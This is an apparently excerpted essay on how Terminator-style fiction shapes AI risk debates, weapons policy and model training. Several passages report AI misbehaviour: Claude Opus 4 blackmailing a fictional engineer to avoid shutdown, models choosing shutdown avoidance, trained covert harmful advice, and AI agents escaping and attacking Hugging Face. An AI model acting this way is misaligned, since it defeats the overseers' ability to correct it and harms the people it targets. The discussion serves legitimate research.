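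Still, the campaigners encouraged the comparison. Conor Fortune (2013), in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, wrote that the April launch had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". The campaigners stood outside the Houses of Parliament in London with a life-size talking robot. In 2014 Wareham published articles titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter herself found that the label seems to affect media coverage, but that changing it made no difference to public support for a ban.

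Opponents of a ban used the films too. Duck of Minerva reports that Nils Melzer, a security expert speaking at a conference on the weapons, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and then promised to be objective. The picture let him present other people's fears as excitable before he had answered them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing such weapons, accused the campaign of "hype" without showing a film image. Carpenter also noticed that a silly reference can ease tension in an argument and remind people who disagree that they belong to the same group of enthusiasts.

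The label is awkward for the campaign, whose main arguments have little to do with an AI revolt. In the handbook, two lawyers argue that a weapon could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. They add that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes. The roboticist Noel Sharkey lists ten dangers, and none of them is a machine uprising like Skynet's, which begins when it refuses to be shut down. One of the ten arises from a machine's obedience, since governments could use the weapons to suppress protest where soldiers might refuse to fire on their own people.

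Sharkey also warns of a danger closer to the films. Two countries' weapons could react to each other so quickly that they start a war before anyone can intervene. Kyle Reese's account of Skynet deciding humanity's fate in a microsecond conveys that speed vividly, but in Sharkey's scenario neither people nor machines decide to start the war.

### Terminators at the Pentagon

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". Reynolds (2023), in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes him wondering what happens when a machine with AI can inflict mortal harm, and how to know what is in its mind. By that October, according to Obozintsev, The New York Times was using the phrase for the military's debate about how much independence to give weapons, so even readers who had never seen *The Terminator* could have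 learned of the problem under the film's name.

Selva was explaining a problem that exists regardless of the film, that commanders need to predict what their weapons will do. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, instead used the film to ask how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and those machines made faster decisions, even bad ones.

In Work's question the Terminators belong to a rival country, whereas in the first film they serve an AI that its makers have lost control of. An official who took the film as a warning might decide that nobody should build Skynet, but one who pictures Terminators in Chinese or Russian hands may decide that America needs its own, or at least a defence against them. Work was raising a problem and did not call for an arms race, but Reynolds worries that this way of talking encourages one.

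Other officials have mentioned science fiction to persuade sceptics that military AI is real and deserves to be taken seriously. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who had not tried the technology thought of it as science fiction, and that "we have to have people believe it's real". In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise the government, wrote that AI would not stay in "the realm of science fiction".

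Stuff (2024), in an article for the fortieth anniversary of *The Terminator*, draws a more hopeful comparison, likening the claim that AI could reduce accidental deaths in war to Schwarzenegger's role as a protector in *Terminator 2*. The United States made similar claims in its written contributions to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022, presenting autonomous weapons as a way to protect people, carry out commanders' orders and use force with superhuman accuracy. These weapons resemble the guardian Terminator, but the resemblance is little evidence that the film influenced the claims, because a defence department would want accuracy and obedience from any weapon.

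Reynolds is more concerned about what such references leave out. He argues that while officials talk about Terminators, AI is entering war through data processing, intelligence analysis and support for decisions about targets. The technology company Palantir had recently claimed that its software was informing targeting in Ukraine. He also gives the older example of Ronald Reagan's missile defence project, which became associated with *Star Wars*. But when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the project's advisory panel in 1985, he objected that nobody could trust the software.

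Reynolds shows clearly that officials use these references, but has less evidence that they distract anyone. The Pentagon went ahead with Project Maven and its other data systems regardless of what its leaders said about Terminators, so the people running those programmes were evidently not distracted. Legislators and voters are more likely to have missed the dull applications, but showing that would require comparing what they knew with what they had heard. Reynolds accepts that fiction can also help military analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking.

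### Alarm, dismissal and explanation

Politicians and business leaders have used the Terminator both to raise concern about AI and to play down that concern. Stuff reports that Elon Musk has repeatedly mentioned the films when warning about superintelligence. In 2023 Paul Scully, then a British technology minister, told a London conference that people who talked only about the end of humanity in "some rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI could do.

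Scully's "only" makes the remark more reasonable than a flat dismissal. But by choosing that scenario, he could set aside the danger without discussing whether a badly specified goal might lead to a loss of control. The American investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published the same year. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) note in *The Stories We Govern By* that he associates critics of technology with dystopian stories such as Frankenstein and the Terminator. This lets him treat unrelated objections about inequality or ethics as though they came from the same stories.

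A writer in Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online foreign policy magazine, described weapons that would fit in a shipping container, fly off and kill people with certain characteristics, such as a particular skin colour. The writer then added, "Science fiction? Not really", and said it could happen tomorrow. The denial was meant to alarm readers who had started to picture a film by telling them that the technology existed. The argument depends on whether it did, and the comparison with science fiction cannot establish that.

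The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, explains their danger by contrasting them with Skynet. According to Stuff, he says the main risk is how well the weapons might follow instructions, rather than that a conscious system would go rogue. He imagines swarms of small, cheap drones with explosive charges, which their owners could use as weapons of mass destruction. Readers can follow his point if they know only that Skynet disobeys people, but someone who reads quickly may remember Skynet better than the correction.

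Stuff's article concludes that the first film's greatest legacy has arguably been to distort how people think and speak about AI. Its examples show that the film gives people a common vocabulary. It is harder to say whether they would think better without it, since Scully, Musk and Russell each used the reference for a different purpose.

### From stories to government priorities

Oldenburg and Papyshev study how visions of the future affect AI policy, using manifestos rather than films. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised communities. In their reading, all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI wants an international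 "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen free markets, and DAIR the ability for communities to refuse harmful technology.

*The Sarah Connor Chronicles* has the same sense of inevitability, but these writers could all have arrived at it without the series. A company that has invested heavily in AI has a reason to call its success inevitable, and campaigners can press for quick action by saying that disaster is otherwise certain.

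Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for similar assumptions in public policy. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model as one trigger for regulation. They think this suggests officials assumed that more computing would mean more danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, which they think assumes that people can recognise the risks in advance. The British government's AI Security Institute, in their view, addresses both possible catastrophe and present harms.

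These similarities do not show that a story caused a policy. A regulator might choose a computing threshold because computing is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also chose only one text to represent each camp.

The government documents they describe are mostly about competition and national development. A 2025 American order refers to keeping global leadership in AI, Russian policy aims at independence from Western platforms, and Chinese policy ties AI to economic modernisation. These priorities are closer to Work's question about rival countries' Terminators than to the war between humans and machines. If stories do guide governments, the story of a race between nations may matter more than that of a revolt.

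### Comparisons after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave journalists a real event to compare with the fiction. Fortune compared OpenAI's first announcement to science fiction, conveying how strange the news was. Engadget mentioned a takeover by rogue agents only to reassure readers that the attack was not one. Don't Worry About the Vase imagined the events as an implausibly neat story to credit the people who had predicted them.

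Three examples are too few to show whether the attack made such comparisons more common. Obozintsev's sample suggests why journalists might have found the Terminator less useful than usual. In her examples, a weapon was likened to the Terminator and a human-sounding machine to HAL. The OpenAI agents had neither bodies nor voices, so a picture of a metal skeleton would have illustrated almost nothing they did.

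## Whether to use these stories when explaining AI risk

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that this image leads people to imagine a scheming machine, when real AI systems have no malice or human intent.

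The institute could not choose the pictures, but anyone who explains AI risk to the public has to decide what to say when a listener brings up the film.

### Disowning the comparison

After a clip from *Terminator 2* played on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, host Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was "for real". Piper said that AI risk did not look much like the Terminator. She thought films about robots that come to loathe humanity and arrive with guns had hurt work on the subject, because anyone who pictures those robots will find the whole idea ridiculous. Three years earlier, the podcaster Sam Harris had told Eliezer Yudkowsky that spontaneously malicious robots were "a cartoon fear". Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article.

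In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, the pseudonymous writer skluug quoted both conversations and argued that such denials are a mistake. These denials combine two complaints, that the comparison is inaccurate and that it is embarrassing.

It is fair to call the robots and the war inaccurate, but the criticism is weaker when it comes to malice. As skluug points out, Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. Piper's description fits AM, the torturer in Ellison's story, much better than it fits Skynet.

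A writer trying to distance AI risk from the film can also misdescribe the risk. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". In a comment below skluug's post, someone who is evidently Matthews accepted the correction and said he had not seen the film for a while.

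skluug suspects that many experts reject the comparison to The Terminator because they do not want to sound crazy, and calls this dishonest if the comparison is accurate. Rejecting it may not make them sound less crazy either, because much of what sounds crazy about the film is that an AI exterminates humanity. An expert who says the risk is nothing like The Terminator and then describes human extinction will leave the audience confused.

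Nobody in this exchange had measured how often the comparison makes people laugh at the risk. The picture experiment by Bingaman and colleagues doesn't answer that question, because they asked about support for AI, not whether a warning sounded credible. Scully's remark about a "Terminator-style scenario" shows that a politician can use the film to make a warning sound excitable, but he could have done so whether or not the experts had disowned the film.

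### Accepting it

skluug would have told Yglesias that the danger was real, apart from the time travel. The post reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. On this view, the same two claims make the films plausible and the risk worth taking seriously, so an expert who rejects the films throws away something the audience already understands.

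This answer is more respectful of the listener and is correct on the two claims, but it goes too far in explaining why the stories exist. skluug writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might do so. But Butler said he was mocking bad arguments, Čapek was writing about people, and Cameron began with a dream about a skeleton, so the popularity of their fictional machines is poor evidence for either claim.

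A plain "yes" also leaves the rest of the plot uncorrected. skluug concedes that Skynet never does anything particularly clever and that the humans get a roughly fair fight, and concludes that the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". An expert who accepts the comparison therefore still has to correct it. In practice, this answer could end up close to Piper's. The difference is whether the expert starts with what the film gets right or what it gets wrong, and nobody has shown which order listeners remember better.

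### The asteroid films

The post's main practical argument is that films have helped with a similar problem before. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who described on a podcast how the United States came to support tracking dangerous asteroids. People saw a comet hit Jupiter, and then two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". Ord said the campaign won support around the same time, and that this support stayed bipartisan.

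The dates fit only loosely. The comet struck in July 1994, and both films came out in 1998, the year NASA committed itself to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. But Congress had asked NASA to study the problem in 1990, and scientists working for the agency had proposed a survey by 1992. The films therefore cannot have started the effort, although they may have made it easier to sustain. Ord also thought they were the first asteroid films, but *Meteor* had appeared in 1979, almost twenty years before NASA's commitment.

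Asteroid impacts and AI takeover also differ in ways that matter for policy. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, no company profits from creating the danger, and few people object to building telescopes. Experts disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, and the remedies would restrict some of the world's richest companies. skluug acknowledges that Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

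*The Terminator* is awkward evidence for the power of films. skluug asks how one of the most famous threats in fiction can also be one of the most neglected problems in reality, and blames experts who insist that the fictional and real threats are unrelated. A simpler explanation is that a famous film does little for a cause until something happens in the real world. The asteroid films that Ord credits, for example, came after the comet.

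With AI, the films came more than forty years before the nearest equivalent to the comet, the attack on Hugging Face. WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) reports that 22 July 2026 became known as "Skynet Day" as news of the attack alarmed people around the world. Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

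The article is a fair example of the comparison's strengths and weaknesses. It opens with Cameron's warning and moves quickly to slow governments, the American military's growing use of AI and people's desire for the technology's benefits. It also says that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". But it describes one advanced model escaping and breaking into a company on its own, as such a film would. The involvement of hundreds of agents and the missed warnings became public only a month later. It is hard to tell whether the nickname will help anyone win support for safety rules, because the attack would have been frightening under any name.

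### The complaint about distraction

Hermann rejects the films for a different reason. "Science-fiction distracts from the real challenges of AI," she wrote in her 2018 essay for HIIG. Her main example was predictive policing in the United States, where software trained on past records sends the police back to the groups they had already singled out, mostly African Americans. She also mentioned Aya Jaff, a programmer who writes software for narrow tasks and finds people imagine her building Hollywood robots that might take over the world.

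By 2024 Hermann was more cautious. She wrote that it "remains a subject of debate" whether warnings of extinction are more than marketing and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions. She added that some of the people who warn against unrestricted AI development are developing it without restriction, and called this "criti-hype", a term from the historian Lee Vinsel. When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful.

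Her complaint depends on people having a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about Skynet leaves less for biased software. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried people more.

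The experiments address the claim about public concern better than they address Reynolds's complaint, which was about officials. Reading a headline is brief, and people can hold two worries at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills. The choice between present and future harms is also less clear than it was in 2018. When AI agents break into a company's servers, the company is harmed now, and people who worry about takeover have a case to study.

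### Telling different stories

The Future of Life Institute has tried to replace Terminator-style stories with hopeful ones. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI. One entry described a central AI that shares out goods fairly, and another described digital nations without borders. The institute also worked with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society to set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Javorsky justified this approach to Scientific American by arguing that people cannot steer towards a good future they have not imagined.

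The winning script in a contest for hopeful stories is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until a murder shakes them. The murder is an example of good-story bias. Even in a hopeful story, the writer needed something to go wrong, and because the AI works well, the trouble had to come from elsewhere.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Jenn Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed experts about which stories are missing. The experts described a public conversation split between AI as a cure for political problems and AI as robots that take people's jobs. One suggested there was a "story crisis", and another said the everyday uses of AI get so little attention because "no-one likes a boring story". The experts wanted more stories about art, culture, science and education, and about whom AI leaves worse off.

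Chubb wants realistic stories that include more kinds of people, which is different from wanting hopeful stories. If a film about a benevolent AI convinced viewers that such systems will be safe, they would still be treating fiction as evidence.

Scientific American describes prizes, courses and plans for more stories, but no test of whether any of them changed what an audience expects. It cites a University of Texas at Austin survey to support its claim that entertainment strongly shapes perceptions of AI. This appears to be the survey by Nader and colleagues, whose results on takeover were much weaker than that claim. The article also cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that a chatbot gave hostile answers to people who expected it to be manipulative. That is a reason to care what users expect, but it does not show that a new television series would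 change those expectations.

Some researchers have used dramatic experiments instead of stories. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published tests in which models blackmailed an engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. An experiment is better evidence than a film because its designers do not control the outcome. However, they do write the scenario, and Anthropic now thinks that this one may have resembled a story too closely.

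### Stories in the training text of AI systems

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then make it a helpful assistant, in a stage called post-training. The pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, in fiction and in serious writing about AI risk. Some researchers therefore worry that a model given the role of an AI will behave like the AIs in that text. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

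Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of test runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the fuller technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did little to prepare it for acting on its own, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI would behave. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as one would expect if it were slipping out of its trained role into a more general one.

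Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fiction about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

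The remedy's success does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail, however. The researchers did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail anyone. They also got a large improvement from chats in which the model advises a person with an ethical problem, and those chats were not stories about AI. On social media Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a phrase that covers news, blog posts and research as well as novels. Ars Technica narrowed this to fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

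In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the cause. They trained small language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional minds such as HAL. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the text. AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Each model answered thousands of questions by choosing between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

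| Training text | Questions on situations covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the harmful choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to guessing, and the added bad examples made no difference on the other questions. The effect of good examples is much clearer, and it lasted through post-training. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples made the harmful choice 9 per cent of the time and the one with ordinary text 34 per cent. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also did better after post-training than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure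 to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

None of these figures measures the effect of fiction alone, because the filter removed both novels and technical articles, and the added documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction. In a separate trial, Tice and colleagues used only stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things, or because the targeted documents were closer to the test questions. If stories about well-behaved AI have a weak effect for these reasons, stories about rogue AI may too.

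Stories can influence a language model's behaviour even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The retrained model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user, up from 0.3 per cent before this training, and in none with a polite one. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. If that holds for films, HAL, who is courteous and good at his job, would be a worse influence than a Terminator. But the experiment used a concentrated set of stories late in training, whereas HAL is a tiny part of the text a model learns from.

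There are reasons to doubt that any of this matters much for the most capable systems. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and their tests had models choose answers, which is easier than carrying out a plan. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, expects post-training to use a growing share of the computing and therefore to have more influence on how models behave. It admits in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that no formal argument connects a larger share of computing to greater influence. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher whose essay helped inspire those experiments, called the idea still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

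Some critics have told the AI Futures Project to stop publishing its scenarios in case they bring about what they describe. The experiments give little support to that demand. Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well to unfiltered text helped far more. Many of those examples show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so developers who used them would not have to remove descriptions of the danger from the training text, and nobody would have to stop writing about it.
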